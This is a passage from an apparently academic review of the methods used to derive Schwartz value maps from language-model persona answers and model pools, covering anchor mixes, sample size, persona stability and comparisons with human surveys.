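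The model could also have linked values in ways that contradict the theory. If it linked tradition with stimulation, those two values would be close together on the map. If each anchor raised both its own value and the opposite one, as in cos 2(fᵢ − t), opposing values would correlate at 1 and share a point. Schwartz's order appears only if the models' assumptions about people roughly agree with it.

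### Changing the mix of anchors

Real samples don't contain equal numbers of people devoted to each value. If scores follow the cosine, an uneven mix changes the spacing of the values but not their order. Suppose 40% of the personas have a self-transcendence anchor, 40% a self-enhancement anchor, and 10% each an openness or a conservation anchor. A value halfway between self-transcendence and openness is a quarter of a circle from one halfway between self-transcendence and conservation, so the two would be uncorrelated if the anchors were evenly spread. In this mix they correlate at 0.60, which brings them closer together on the map. All the values still lie on a perfect circle, but they crowd towards self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

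Three different anchors are enough to produce a complete circle with all 19 values in order. Two opposite anchors, such as self-transcendence and self-enhancement, produce only a line, with values from opposite sides of the circle clustered at opposite ends. The anchors don't affect answers about values exactly in between, so the correlations for those values are undefined, or due to chance if the answers vary at random.

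*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tests different mixes on newer models. The researchers gave the 40-item questionnaire to seven models, including three open models from 2025: Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each of ten prompts described a person who greatly values one of the ten original values, and each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7. The researchers then combined the answers in five ways, three of which used an estimate that 53% of people have no single dominant value. The table gives the average similarity to the human map, where 100 would be a perfect match.

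| Mix of personas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all ten values | 79.4 |
| Human shares, leaving out people without a dominant value | 80.9 |
| Human shares, with the remaining 53% divided equally among the values | 81.8 |
| Human shares, with the remaining 53% answered by the model without a persona | 82.8 |
| Shares based on how human-like the correlations were under each prompt | 78.8 |

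Individual results ranged from 71.1 to 88.4, which corresponds to a mismatch of 0.12 to 0.29, slightly worse than in the earlier study. Ten values in random order would score about 17 on average, so the main result holds for these models too. The newer models did no better. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest average, 74.5, and the much older Mixtral 8x7B had the highest, 86.7.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that simulations benefit from human-like shares. The improvement is small, as the derivation would predict. The average scores of the five mixes lie within four points of each other, while those of the seven models differ by up to 12. Yehudai and colleagues also suggest that a model without a persona is the best stand-in for people without a dominant value. But if such a model always gives the average profile of the anchored personas, adding its rows to the data shrinks every variance and covariance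 by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. Any gain must therefore come from differences between its profile and that average, or from variation among its own answers.

The last mix in the table had the lowest average. It gives a prompt more weight when the correlations across its 100 repetitions resemble the human ones. Those repetitions all share one profile, so the weights depend largely on chance deviations from it.

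### Three hundred rows from about forty prompts

The value-anchor tables of Rozen and colleagues have 300 rows but far fewer than 300 different personas. The paper's appendix lists 20 anchor texts, one for each of the 19 values and one for animal welfare, although the analysis of the score curves mentions only 19. If all 20 were used, each would appear 15 times. The questionnaire has male and female versions, which doubles the number of distinct prompts to about 40. At temperature 0, a model gives the same or nearly the same answers to identical prompts, so each row has about seven copies on average.

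Copying rows doesn't change the correlations, so the map would look the same with 40 rows as with 300. But the copies make the map look more precise than it is. A correlation of 0.11 is significant at the 5% level with 300 independent rows, but with 20 it has to reach 0.44.

Survey researchers have a standard correction for samples in which the respondents come in similar groups. For the mean of one value, the effective sample size is

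n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per anchor, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between anchors. With N = 300 and m = 15, n is 20 if all the variance lies between anchors. It is 22 if ρ is 0.9 and about 38 if ρ is 0.5.

A higher temperature raises the effective sample size in this formula, but only because the personas become less consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that in simulated opinion surveys, raising the temperature or adding backstories made each simulated person answer more randomly. With a Qwen model, the agreement between a persona's answers on two occasions was only 33% to 59% of the human level, and opinions changed about twice as much in a simulated panel as in the real one.

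Different wording doesn't guarantee different respondents either. The names prompt had 300 unique combinations, but they came from three titles and five ethnic groups. If a model responds only to those, the 300 names amount to 15 respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites an argument that prompts with a single attribute produce only a few generic personas. The names data for GPT-4 at temperature 0 fit this description. Six values, including benevolence (caring) and self-direction (action), had the same mean to two decimals, probably because the model gave them the top rating for almost every name.

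A value anchor is also a single attribute, but it bears directly on what the questionnaire measures, so a few anchors can produce large differences. Because the anchors cover Schwartz's whole list and are not a random sample from a larger population, the main uncertainty is whether other texts for the same values would give the same map. Researchers can't resolve this by adding more runs. They would need several texts for each value and would have to resample those texts when estimating the uncertainty.

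Yehudai and colleagues instead drew 100 random samples of 500 answers each and used a t-test to check whether the average agreement with human data differed from zero. The test treats answers to the same ten prompts as independent. The p-value also shrinks as the researchers draw more samples from the same answers, so it can't show whether the agreement would hold for new prompts.

### Where the order comes from

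Rozen and colleagues conclude that the human-like correlations arose without explicit instructions and suggest that the models implicitly understand how values are structured. A sceptic could reply that the researchers built the circle into the data. They took the anchors from a list based on Schwartz's theory, used one for nearly every part of the circle, and measured the result with a questionnaire for the same 19 values. This ensured that the personas differed mainly in the ways the theory describes.

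The derivation supports part of each view. The choice of anchors explains why the variation covers the whole circle, and it helps explain why the maps are much cleaner than those from names or demographic details. It doesn't explain the order of the values, because the same anchors without spillover would produce no order. The models had to supply the order by connecting a text such as "obeying all rules and laws" with values it doesn't mention, such as tradition or security.

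However, longer prompts can contain some of these connections. Yehudai and colleagues' description of tradition includes being humble and respectful, and their description of security includes social order. They also tried prompts that gave only the name of the value. For this test, they had the models agree or disagree with statements about personality, politics and ethics, then correlated the values across these topics. With full descriptions, conservation correlated negatively with openness to change, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. With names alone, the expected pattern only partly appeared. Rozen and colleagues' anchors are shorter and so reveal less, but they are still more informative than a name.

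The models may also rely more on similarities between words than on knowledge about people, since the meanings of value words alone can produce a similar circle. Behaviour that the prompts don't describe is a better test of that knowledge. Yehudai and colleagues compared the links between values and behaviour in the models with those in human studies, using a charity game and questionnaires on donations, helping, personality and everyday actions. In one set of results, the average correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3-8B to 0.68 for Qwen3-235B. But for helping and sharing, Llama-3-8B's pattern had almost no correlation with the human one (−0.04).

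Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the internal directions for values a model expresses when prompted to with those for values it expresses without such a prompt. Their shared part formed clusters in line with Schwartz's theory, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of its variance. The differences between them did not form Schwartz's circle. The arrangement therefore seems to be part of how the model represents values in general, not only of how it handles persona prompts.

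The preprint concludes that language models don't have a consistent, human-like value system of their own. The value-anchor map describes which values a model associates with one another in the people it imitates.

Researchers could test this expectation more strictly by leaving out most of the anchors. Three anchors, such as universalism (concern), achievement and tradition, should be enough to put all 19 values in order if scores fall with distance. If a model raised only the anchored value, the other 16 would not vary. Rozen and colleagues supplied six datasets of 300 personas each with their paper. If these include the value-anchor runs, the test needs no new runs.

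## Personas built from demographics, characters or survey records

Most persona prompts give information other than a value, such as a person's age and job, the name of a famous character, or someone's answers to a different survey, so the model has to work out what the person values. In the comparison by Rozen and colleagues, prompts with demographic details, invented characters or names usually gave maps further from the human one. These prompts also make it less certain that a row describes the person in the prompt. Researchers have checked whether personas keep their values when the conversation changes, and whether they answer like the real people they represent.

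### Whether personas keep their places

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, simulated two populations with 21 models. One was 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's fiction, including a dragon and a giant spider, and the other was 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela, Marilyn Monroe and Joseph Stalin. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or chess. After three more messages, the researchers asked one item from the PVQ-40. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so the model never saw its other answers.

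Their main measure was rank-order stability. For each value, they ranked the personas by their ratings after one topic and again after another, then correlated the two rankings. They averaged these correlations over all pairs of topics and all ten values. A stability of 1 would mean that every persona kept its rank.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model, scoring 0.43 for the characters and 0.50 for the famous people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 and 0.46, and the Llama 2 and Phi models were mostly much less stable. Two long-term studies of people found higher stability than in any of the models, with 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though the people had years to change and only the topic changed for the models.

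Low stability affects any map drawn from such data. Suppose a persona's rating of a value consists of a lasting level and a shift caused by the conversation. Let s be the share of the variance between personas that comes from the lasting levels, which rank-order stability roughly measures. If s is the same for two values, their correlation after one topic is

r = sρ + (1 − s)κ,

where ρ is the correlation between the lasting levels and κ is the correlation between the shifts. If ρ is −0.80 and the shifts are unrelated, a stability of 0.43 gives an observed correlation of only −0.34. But the shifts may well be related, because all of a persona's answers follow the same conversation. If a joke makes Gandalf rate both hedonism and stimulation higher, it adds to κ. When s is below one half, the conversations have more weight in the correlation than the personas do.

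Averaging each persona's ratings over the five topics before correlating them would help, because the shifts partly cancel out. In this example, it would raise s from 0.43 to 0.79 and change the correlation to −0.63.

Longer conversations made the problem worse. With Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the characters' rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.16 after 43, while each character's own order of values stayed about as stable. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters drifted towards a similar profile, and they suspect the cause is training models to behave like assistants. If Gandalf and Sauron both end up rating benevolence above power, each can have a stable profile while the differences between them disappear.

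### The leaderboard's tests of structure

Rank-order stability concerns one value at a time, so it can't show whether the values form a circle. *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the same research group (the Flowers Team at the French institute INRIA), adds tests of structure. It uses a new population of 50 personas and nine settings, five of which have conversations that begin with Reddit posts. The other four include conversations about chess and grammar, and two settings with no conversation, one of which uses the Schwartz Value Survey.

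In the original study, every persona discussed the same topic before its answers were compared. The leaderboard mostly gives each persona a different topic, so differences between rows come partly from the topics.

One test of structure is the Stress of a two-dimensional map. The others come from confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a model with one underlying factor per value reproduces the relationships between the items. The Flowers Team fits a separate model for each of the four broad regions of the circle and reports three measures:

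- CFI compares the fit with that of a more restricted model and should be above 0.90.
- SRMR measures the gap between the observed and reproduced relationships and should be below 0.08.
- RMSEA also measures misfit, but takes the complexity of the model into account. It should be below 0.08 as well.

Each analysis covers a single region, so these measures can show whether tradition, conformity and security items form the expected groups, but not whether the four regions are in the right order.

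The leaderboard's pages give conflicting accounts of the map. The methodology page describes an MDS of the 40 items that starts from the theoretical circle. The page on Microsoft's phi-4 model, also by the Flowers Team, describes a factor analysis of the values with varimax rotation, which turns the axes so that each value lies mainly along one of them. The tool it names, from the Python library scikit-learn, doesn't calculate Stress or accept a starting layout of points, so the published Stress figures probably come from the MDS. Both pages mention a theoretical start, so the order of the values in the pictures is weak evidence for Schwartz's theory.

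The Flowers Team lists results for 31 models, the newest from spring 2025. The table shows some of them, plus a row labelled "dummy" that can serve as a baseline because its stability is close to zero, as it would be for random answers.

| Model | Rank-order stability | Stress | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.845 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.151 | 0.707 | 0.248 | 0.287 |
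| Qwen3-235B | 0.679 | 0.181 | 0.719 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.497 | 0.195 | 0.698 | 0.272 | 0.274 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.467 | 0.522 | 0.497 |
| phi-4 | 0.099 | 0.251 | 0.427 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| Dummy | −0.009 | 0.293 | 0.376 | 0.622 | 0.592 |

Stability has improved. Fourteen of the 31 models on the leaderboard exceed 0.66, the higher of the two human figures in the original study. The leaderboard seems to be the harder test, since Mixtral, the best model in that study, scores only 0.281 on it.

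The evidence for human-like structure is weaker. The lowest Stress is about half that of the dummy row, so the better models' answers contain structure that fits in two dimensions. But no model meets any of the three thresholds for the factor analyses. This may be partly because 50 personas are few for this kind of analysis. For phi-4, CFI is 0.828 without a conversation and 0.145 in the setting with the longest Reddit posts. In another setting, CFI is exactly 0, while SRMR and RMSEA are exactly 1. These exact values look like placeholders for failed analyses, in which case the published averages include analyses that produced no result as well as those with poor fit.

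### Personas compared with real people

The studies of characters can measure consistency but not accuracy, because there are no real PVQ-40 answers from Gandalf or Abraham Lincoln to compare against. Three studies from 2026 used real survey respondents instead. *Plausible but Not Valid*, mentioned earlier, is an audit based on a survey of Lithuanian employees. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, used a large panel whose members had completed many questionnaires. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used American data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

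| Study | People | Information in the persona prompt | Questions for the model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plausible but Not Valid* | 263 employees, 100 of whom serve as personas | Up to 11 details, such as age, role and sector | 68 items on work and organisational change | 37 |
| Lee and Wang | 2,058 panel members, 40 for each comparison | All of a person's answers to one questionnaire | A different questionnaire | 3 |
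| Taday Morocho and colleagues | About 2,350 respondents per model | Eight attributes, such as age, religion and income | 31 survey questions | 2 |

None of these studies used a questionnaire for Schwartz's values, but a map of values also depends on how much the rows differ and which answers vary together.

The Lithuanian audit gives the most detailed results on correlations between items. In the best case, a model's correlations across all pairs of items agreed with the human ones at 0.81, while those from the real answers of the 100 people behind the personas agreed with the full sample at 0.92. The models also made different concepts too similar. In their answers, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire failed a standard test of distinctness, compared with 33% in people's answers. Five models exaggerated the effect of attitudes toward change on performance through engagement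 at work, with estimates of 0.69 to 1.19, compared with 0.16 for people.

*Plausible but Not Valid* also compares the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human data, the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.886. A copula based only on the other 163 employees scored 0.824, and the best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814.

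This comparison favours the copula in one respect, because the copula is fitted to human answers to the same questions, while the models are given only a profile. A researcher who already has answers from 163 people has little reason to simulate more with a language model. A model would be more useful for a questionnaire that nobody has answered yet, because there would be no data to fit a copula to.

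Lee and Wang come closer to that situation. They gave a model one person's answers to one questionnaire, such as a personality questionnaire, and asked it to complete another, such as an empathy questionnaire, as that person. For each of 139 pairs of questionnaires or scales, they correlated 40 people's real scores on the first with the simulated scores on the second, and compared the result with the correlation between the two sets of real scores. Across the pairs, the simulated and human correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73 for all three models. The simulated correlation had the same sign as the human one in 83% to 87% of cases.

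The sizes were less accurate, with average errors of 0.19 to 0.32. With only 40 people, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.13, so sampling explains a large part of the 0.19 but not of the 0.32. The direction of inference also mattered. The correlation was 0.63 when Qwen 3.8 inferred conscientiousness from empathy, but −0.41 when it inferred empathy from conscientiousness. A map needs a single distance between each pair of traits, and the first result would place these two close together while the second would place them far apart.

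The World Values Survey study scored each answer by whether it matched the real respondent's answer. Without a persona, Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of the time and Qwen3-4B 39.1%. With eight personal attributes in the prompt, the figures were 36.6% and 39.8%, and neither change was significant. Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time.

Accuracy on single answers is not enough for a map, because even without a persona, a model can do better than chance by choosing a common answer for everyone. In these figures, a table of almost identical rows therefore scored about as well as a table of detailed personas.

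### What more detail changes

Lee and Wang tested how adding information about a person changes a model's answers to a six-item questionnaire about the wish to find the best possible option. They used entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread over the five response options; a perfectly even spread has an entropy of 2.32 bits. Real people averaged 2.20 bits, and Llama 3.1 without a persona averaged 1.24. When the model was given each person's answers to a personality questionnaire, its average rose to 2.01.

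Without a persona, the model chose the middle of the five options 60% of the time and one of the two extremes otherwise. Its variance was similar to the human variance even though it never chose the other two options, so comparing variances alone would have hidden the difference. Raising the temperature did not make up for the missing information about the person, since it made the simulated correlations less accurate in all three models.

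The Lithuanian audit added information step by step. With the full profile, the models' average score was 0.18 higher than without one. Most of the gain came from just two details:

| Profile | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.52 |
| Gender and age | 0.67 |
| Gender, age, role and education | 0.61 |
| Full profile | 0.70 |

Adding a description of recent changes in the person's organisation made almost no difference. Models also differed widely around the average, from a gain of 0.61 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

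More demographic detail may help so little partly because demographics barely predict how individuals' answers differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested this by giving the copula the same profiles as the language models. Its cross-validated score was no better with the profiles than without them. In the human data, gender made no detectable difference to any of the 12 scores, while managers and other employees differed on seven.

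Answers to other questionnaires contain much more information about a person. Lee and Wang gave Llama 3.1 a person's answers to 14 questionnaires at once and had it complete another. Across 19 target scales, the simulated scores correlated with the same people's real scores at 0.42 on average. When the model was given only one questionnaire, the average across 139 questionnaire pairs was 0.20. But the best single questionnaire worked better than all 14 together for ten of the 13 targets that could be compared, so the relevance of the detail seems to matter more than the amount. For conscientiousness, the best questionnaire contained nearly the same questions as the target.

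### Stereotyped answers and compressed variance

Two distortions in persona data matter particularly for a map. In the first, a model reduces a profile to a simple type, such as a hardworking manager, and answers every question as that type would. This inflates correlations between answers because it leaves out the peculiarities that make real people's answers diverge.

Suppose two survey items each have a variance of 1, with 0.36 coming from a general attitude that affects both and 0.64 from influences specific to each item. The items then correlate at 0.36. If a model reproduces the general attitude correctly but only a quarter of the specific variance, each item's variance falls to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. This loss reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.72 and almost doubles the correlation, to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69.

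*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) tested personality questionnaires on models prompted to simulate different personality types. In human samples, the answers usually separate into five largely independent factors, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The models' answers did not separate as clearly, and the models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. A tendency to agree with everything would be harder to notice in the PVQ-40, a values questionnaire with no reversed items.

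The Lithuanian audit fits the idea of stereotyping better. Its models' answers on separate aspects of a questionnaire reflected one general tendency more than people's answers did. *Plausible but Not Valid* hypothesizes that the models may reduce a persona to a single direction, such as "conscientious", or keep reusing the same rating for similarly worded items.

However, the models didn't exaggerate every group difference. Changing only a persona's role between manager and non-manager shifted the scores by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Even an accurate group difference can inflate correlations if scores vary too little within each group. If a third of the sample are managers, a difference of this size explains about 4% of the variance among people, but it would explain 16% if the spread within each group were half as large.

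Strong stereotyping could turn the circle of values into a line on the map. If a model divided Tolkien's characters into good and evil and answered accordingly, benevolence and universalism would end up together at one end and power and achievement at the other. The problem wouldn't show up in the Stress value, which would be low because a line fits perfectly on a plane.

The second distortion is compressed variance, which means that the personas differ too little. Suppose the personas' underlying ratings of two opposing values correlate at −0.80, and each rating also contains independent chance variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The observed correlation depends on how much the personas differ:

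| Standard deviation between personas | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.73 |
| 0.3 points | −0.40 |
| 0.1 points | −0.08 |

With 50 personas, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so −0.08 could easily come out positive in another run. Stretching the ratings to match the human spread wouldn't change the correlation, because correlations don't depend on scale. Drift in long conversations also shrinks the differences between personas.

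The audit's abstract reports a standard deviation of 0.79 for synthetic respondents and 1.19 for people. These figures measure how much one respondent's answers vary across items, but correlations depend on how much answers to the same item vary between respondents. A model could use a narrow part of the scale and still separate its personas well, so researchers mapping values should report the spread between respondents for each item or value.

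### Questionnaire answers and other behaviour

Even a persona that answers a questionnaire like the person it represents may not express the same values elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, using seven open-weight models and eight demographic personas. They gave the models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They also calculated how likely each model was to produce prepared replies to everyday questions from the Value Portrait dataset, which uses human ratings to link the replies to values.

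For both methods, they measured how a persona changed the model's value profile and compared this with how the corresponding group differed in the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the change and the survey difference, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Probability of replies |
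|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University level | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The questionnaire answers mostly changed in the same direction as real groups differ, but by about three to three and a half times as much. This looks more like exaggeration than the result for managers in the Lithuanian audit does. The two studies measure size differently, but the prompts may also matter. A prompt containing only "right-wing" gives the model nothing else on which to base the person's values, whereas being a manager is one detail among many in a full profile.

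The probabilities of the replies changed, but overall not in a human-like way. The similarities for men and women are almost mirror images, as are those for right-wing and left-wing personas. This would happen if both personas in a pair shifted the probabilities in nearly the same direction, while the human groups differ in opposite directions. Much of the change may therefore come from having any persona prompt at all.

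Even without personas, the probability measure gave replies linked to the same value no more similar scores than randomly grouped replies, so it may be unable to detect changes in values. The replies do contain some of the relevant information, because Song and colleagues found value structure when they scored the same replies with human raters' judgements. The result applies to fixed replies and doesn't rule out human-like differences in text the models write freely.

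Simulations of Tolkien's characters provide some evidence that a persona's values are linked to its behaviour. Kovač and colleagues had each character decide how many coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters that scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those that scored higher on power and achievement gave less. The correlations were weak, and the one for benevolence was below 0.3 even in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

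### Simulating people as an aim of its own

Much of this criticism concerns how well models imitate people, which is a legitimate subject of research. Social scientists may want to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents, and designers of training software may want simulated students for new teachers to practice with. For these purposes, the model's answers should change with the persona, and a model that expressed the same values when playing Gandalf and Sauron would be consistent but useless as a simulator.

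Kovač and colleagues point out that an assistant may be safer if its values don't change with the role it plays, but simulating a diverse population requires them to change. Persona data can show whether a model can simulate people, but researchers need answers without a persona to learn what the model expresses by default.

Simulated people can also serve as controlled tests of a model. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) had nine language models complete mental-health questionnaires as invented people and explain their answers. They then trained statistical models on such explanations to predict the questionnaire scores. When they applied the statistical models to transcripts of real speech from 63 people with depression and 52 without, up to 68% of the classifications were correct, compared with 55% for always guessing depression. De Duro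 and colleagues say that such personas can expose biases in a model but can't replace validation with human data.

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on its use. A researcher planning a pilot study may only need to know whether two traits are positively or negatively related, which the models in the panel study usually got right. To calculate how many people to recruit, the researcher also needs to know how strong the relationship is. Suppose the real correlation is 0.20 and a simulation gives 0.40, an error well within the range that Lee and Wang found. The researcher would recruit 47 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, but would actually need 194.

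A good result for one model also may not hold for its successor. On the same 14 pairs of questionnaires, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each gave the correct sign for 13 correlations, while the newer Llama 3.3 did so for only 10.

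## Different models as the sample

Models differ even when nobody asks them to play a role, so researchers can also put a different model in each row of the table. This kind of sample, called a model pool, is much like the sample in a human survey. In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. The models differed most in how far they described themselves as having feelings, sensations and an inner voice. That difference can also affect a map of values drawn from a model pool.

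### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

The models came from 16 providers and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 Pro. Each request was sent at temperature 1, contained one item, and asked for one number. No answer could influence another, so any correlation between items must come from differences between the models.

The researchers used three framings. In the neutral one, they told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. In the second, they asked it to answer as a typical human would. In the third, they asked it to look for something in its own functioning that corresponds to the human experience described in the item.

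For each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues reduced a model's answers to one score, based on the first dimension of a factor or principal component analysis. This gave a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. In the neutral framing, the first principal component of this table accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. If all 45 scores correlated equally at r, the first component's share would be

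(1 + 44r)/45,

so 47.1% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.46 between questionnaires. Random numbers in a table of this size would give a share of about 8%.

This result concerns questionnaire scores and is not a value map. Eleven of the 45 questionnaires deal with values and attitudes, and only one of those deals with Schwartz's values. The other 34 cover topics such as anxiety, mindfulness and personality.

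### Missing answers and constant items

In the neutral framing, 7.1% of answers were missing, mostly because the reply contained no usable number. About 3% were missing in the other two framings. To find each questionnaire's dimensions, the researchers used only the models that had answered every item. That left 48 models for a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs and 31 for a 100-item personality questionnaire, but only 13 for a 26-item questionnaire on inner speech and nine for a 39-item questionnaire on anxiety.

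This pattern, which length can't explain, probably arises because some models respond to questions about their inner life with a denial that they have one instead of an answer. Leaving these models out removes one end of the largest difference the study found.

The researchers included these models again when calculating the scores, replacing each missing answer (3.2% of the answers) with the item's average. A model that refuses to rate its inner speech therefore counts as average on that item, which probably makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

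Items that all the remaining models answered identically also had to be removed. Of these 32 items, 30 came from a questionnaire on coping with stress that only two models completed, so they show only that those two models agreed. The other 48 models had no usable answers to that questionnaire and received an average score.

### Inner experience and social desirability

To find out what the main component measures, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six qualities without seeing any model's answers. They then compared the students' ratings with the correlation between each item's answers and the component. Models at the high end gave higher ratings to items about inner life (a correlation of 0.23 across items) and lower ratings to items that would make a person look good (−0.39). In a regression with all six qualities, only inner life and social desirability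 had clear effects, and the effect of social desirability was larger. The six qualities together explained 22% of the differences between items.

So the component combines a tendency to claim experiences with a tendency to admit unflattering things. The two are hard to separate because many of the questionnaires cover distress.

The first version of the paper described the opposite end of the component as a tendency to react to events. This reading relies heavily on BIS/BAS, a questionnaire about responses to reward and punishment that supplies seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations. Answers to "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" correlate with the component at −0.70, while those to "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" correlate at 0.82. It would be odd if models that are overwhelmed by emotion were not also hurt by criticism.

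The numbering of the answers is a more likely explanation. The standard form of BIS/BAS runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a low number means agreement, and the same models agree with both statements. Reversing the whole questionnaire wouldn't change the 47.1%, but the component would look more like a general readiness to accept statements about oneself. However, according to the first version, high-scoring models stood out mainly on items that seem to require human experience, which is evidence against a habit of agreeing with everything.

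The variance between the models fell by about 61% when they simulated a typical human and rose by about 20% when they looked for parallels in their own functioning. Much of the disagreement in the neutral framing may therefore come from models deciding differently whom the question is about. An instruction to play a typical person could also make all answers more uniform, whatever the item's content. Still, some items consistently lost more variance than others. When the pool was randomly split into two groups of 25 models, the two groups' rankings of the items by this loss correlated at 0.58 on average.

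### The value questionnaire

The paper lists its value questionnaire as the Schwartz Values Survey, but the version used has 30 items and a five-point scale. At least some of the items are statements about oneself, such as "I seek out pleasure in life", whereas the original survey asks people to rate named values. Thirty-five of the 50 models answered every item. The researchers retained three factors, the first of which accounts for 20.2% of the items' variance, compared with 59.9% for an anxiety inventory. The models' answers about values therefore varied less along a single dimension than their answers about anxiety did.

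Plisiecki and colleagues report no map of these items and no test of their order, so their study is not evidence for or against a value circle among models. Other researchers could run the test, because the answers are public and vary on all 30 items.

Studies that use different models as the sample would have to allow for the main component of variation between models. The item about pleasure varied 15.8 times as much between models in the neutral framing as in the human simulation, and "I value my creativity and individuality" varied 13.0 times as much. Both are among the 20 items with the highest ratios. The first expresses hedonism and the second self-direction, which are near each other on Schwartz's circle. If some models claim to have such experiences and others deny it, the two items will correlate positively, and part of the circle could appear even if the models don't differ in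 their priorities.

Treating different models as the sample raises a problem of construct equivalence, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as whether a concept such as values means the same for a model as for a person. When models are pooled, the concept also has to mean the same for every model. Otherwise a low rating for pleasure may show that one model gives pleasure a low priority, while the same rating from another model is a denial that it can feel pleasure.

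### What a correlation across models describes

A correlation across a pool of models describes how developers' models differ, not how any one model trades off its values. A correlation of −0.60 between benevolence and power, for example, may come from differences in the developers' training data, the behaviour they reward, or the models' size and age.

Developers can also change the correlation by changing their policies. If they all began to train models to be both more independent and more law-abiding, self-direction and conformity would rise together from one generation to the next. A pool containing both generations could then show a positive correlation between these values, which Schwartz places in opposing regions, even if no model resolved conflicts between them any differently.

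### Response tendencies that centring removes or leaves

Some models may give higher numbers than others, whatever the question. This tendency would raise every correlation between values and could make opposing values appear compatible. Suppose two values have a true correlation of −0.40 and each has a variance of 1. Adding a tendency with a variance of 1 to both raises their covariance from −0.40 to 0.60 and each variance to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.30. A pair with a true correlation of 0.60 would rise to 0.80.

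Centring removes this tendency, but it doesn't remove differences in how strongly models distinguish between values. *Value Portrait* found that most models have similar value profiles, but that within a family, larger models showed clear preferences while smaller ones gave all values similar scores. The table shows centred ratings for three invented models that differ in this way.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Achievement | Power |
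|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Medium model | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Large model | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

All three models rank the values in the same order and in the same proportions. Benevolence and universalism correlate at 1, as do achievement and power, and each value in one pair correlates at −1 with both values in the other. The map would show Schwartz's opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, even though the models have the same relative priorities.

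A tendency to give socially desirable answers would have much the same effect if it raised benevolence and lowered power by similar amounts. Centring would not remove these changes, because they cancel out in the model's mean. *Value Portrait* suggests that training for safe and helpful behaviour explains why the models' profiles are so alike. If some developers train for such behaviour more heavily than others, the models in the pool will differ in how far their benevolence scores exceed their power scores.

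Dividing each model's centred ratings by their standard deviation removes differences in strength. In the example, this makes the three rows identical and the correlations undefined, as they should be for models with the same priorities. But this step can't separate desirable answering from real concern for others if desirable answering changes the shape of the profile. Openness and conservation offer a better test because neither is so obviously the more desirable.

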